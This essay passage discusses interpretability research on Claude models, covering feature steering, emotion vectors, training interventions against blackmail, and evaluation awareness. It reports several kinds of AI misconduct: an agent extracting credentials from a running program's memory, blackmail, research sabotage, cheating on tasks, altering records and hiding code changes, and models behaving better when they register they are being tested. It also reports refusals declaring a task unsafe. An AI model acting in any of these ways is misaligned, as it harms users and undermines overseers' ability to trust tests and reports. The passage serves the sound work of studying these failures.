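Another experiment on Mythos Preview shows how researchers can use steering to learn about a state's content if they record more than how often a failure occurs. A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. The "unsafe and risky code" feature was active intermittently throughout.

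Subtracting this feature made the model search for credentials less often, and so did adding a moderate amount of it. With the feature subtracted, the model did the task by ordinary means, but with the feature added, it often declared the task unsafe and refused. Someone who counted only the searches would miss this difference and might conclude that the feature had no consistent role. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents the risky action along with a negative connotation. On this interpretation, subtracting the feature keeps the idea of searching from coming up, while adding it makes the risk salient enough to trigger a refusal.

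This explanation passes Ramsey's test because it accounts for both results, while merely saying that the feature affects searching does not. Researchers could test the "desperate" vector in the same way, by adding it in a situation where a desperate person would act differently from someone who is merely short of options. For example, they could give the agent a slow but honest solution and a quick dishonest one. If the vector represents having no way forward, adding it should make the model overlook the honest solution or report that none exists. If it represents desperation, the model might acknowledge the honest solution and still take the quick one.

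*When Emotion Descriptors Fail AI Native Functions of Emotion* also raises the possibility that human emotion words do not fit what these vectors do in a model. If so, both "desperate" and "no way forward" might be inadequate labels, and researchers would have to work out what the vectors represent from many experiments of this kind.

Whichever reading is right, it would make sense for developers to give coding agents a legitimate way to report that a task is impossible. This would change the situation and presumably also reduce whatever the "desperate" vector represents.

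### Where the blackmail came from

An explanation from training history accounts for why the model tended to blackmail at all, without referring to the vectors. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible origins for this tendency in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake. The behaviour might have spread from training meant to improve the model's abilities. Or safety training might have had gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from human text.

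They conclude that the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools. Further reinforcement learning also reduced the misconduct, but it should have increased it if either of the other explanations were right. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged a rival's cancer research more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This makes sense if safety training had shaped a character called Claude and the model otherwise drew on stories about AI, many of which portray it as dangerous.

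Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude "views the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story", which attributes representational content to the model. One could instead say that the prompt resembles the opening of such stories and the model continues it accordingly. The experiment with names supports either explanation.

They then added different kinds of training and measured the results. The first four rows of the table show the average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The starting rate of 22 per cent is for Claude Sonnet 4, and it matches the blackmail rate in the emotion study only by coincidence.

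| Added training | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its ethics and values | 22% | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples, about 85 million tokens | 22% | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AI (blackmail only) | 65% | 19% |

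The advice examples are the most surprising of these. The AI in them faces no temptation and takes no action, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much text about temptations like those in the tests. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. The rate was 19 per cent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's principles more closely.

These are interventions on training, so they provide good evidence about causes, but they don't show what the training changed inside the model. The model might have learned to represent blackmail as wrong, or it might have learned to weigh its options before acting, which then leads it away from blackmail. Emotion vectors could help identify what changed. If the "desperate" vector still spiked in the retrained model but the model no longer resorted to blackmail, the training would have broken the link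 between the state and the action. If the spike disappeared, the training would have changed how the model represents its predicament.

Low scores on these tests can also mislead. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on them. But Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the tests. This training brought Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate near zero, yet in situations far from its training the model misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. In follow-up work on simulated deployments, Anthropic describes agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

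Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. In Mythos Preview, cheating on tasks increased during the later stages of training, while destructive actions and deception decreased modestly. Anthropic had difficulty tracing these changes to particular internal representations, partly because the effects of individual features changed as training went on. In some cases, a simple search of the training data for key phrases found examples that had reinforced the behaviour. In those cases, the training history explained the behaviour better than the internal features did, and developers could also use it to identify which data to change.

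### When a model registers that it is being tested

The strongest case for looking inside a model arises when the model responds to the fact that someone is testing it. An engineer who changes one circumstance at a time and counts failures assumes that the results will carry over to real use. They will not if the model behaves better whenever it registers a test. Let *a* be the share of test conversations in which it does so, *r*₁ its failure rate in those conversations, and *r*₀ its failure rate in the others. The engineer will measure

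*a* *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) *r*₀.

Suppose that *a* is 0.8, *r*₁ is 1 per cent and *r*₀ is 10 per cent. The measured rate is then 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 per cent. If real conversations almost never register as tests, the rate among customers will be close to 10 per cent. Running more tests of the same kind would make the engineer more confident in the 2.8 per cent figure without correcting it.

There is evidence that a model can have such awareness without mentioning it in its text. In one safety test, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant for an illegal online market, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation. Its text did not mention a test, but the activation verbaliser described the conversation as a safety evaluation. A reader of the transcript would have concluded that the model refused because of the danger, and could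 not have told whether it would also refuse a real buyer.

Anthropic looked for such awareness in automated safety tests, excluding those that mentioned testing or monitoring. It found signs in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns, usually without any mention of testing in the text, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4 per cent. In real use inside the company, it found signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3 per cent. These figures come mainly from the verbaliser, which agreed only weakly with a separate probe, so the true rates may be higher or lower.

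To find out whether this awareness affects behaviour, the researchers suppressed directions associated with being tested, being monitored, and acting differently when observed. Misconduct increased moderately. The model became more willing to assist misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Steering with unrelated directions had smaller effects or none distinguishable from chance. Earlier Claude models had given broadly similar results. So a model can appear somewhat less willing to assist misuse in a safety test than it would be in real conversations.

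The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a caveat from Anthropic's report on an earlier model, that considering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would be just as suspicious of a real criminal, and suppressing this state would make it less vigilant. thezvi thinks this possibility should not be too hard to test. Researchers could check whether the direction is active when the model sits an ordinary maths exam, where nobody is trying to misuse it, and inactive when a real user makes a harmful request, which would suggest that it represents tests rather than suspicious requests.

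Someone who prefers practice-based explanations could answer that developers should make their tests more realistic and compare the results with real use. This is good advice for common failures, such as invented refund rules. It is less helpful for rare and serious ones, because a developer cannot responsibly wait for customers to encounter them. The developer also needs to know whether the model will notice that a new test is a test, and the model's text may not show this. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* reports that Opus 4.8 commented more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. Counting those comments cannot show whether it notices tests more often or is only more likely to write about them.
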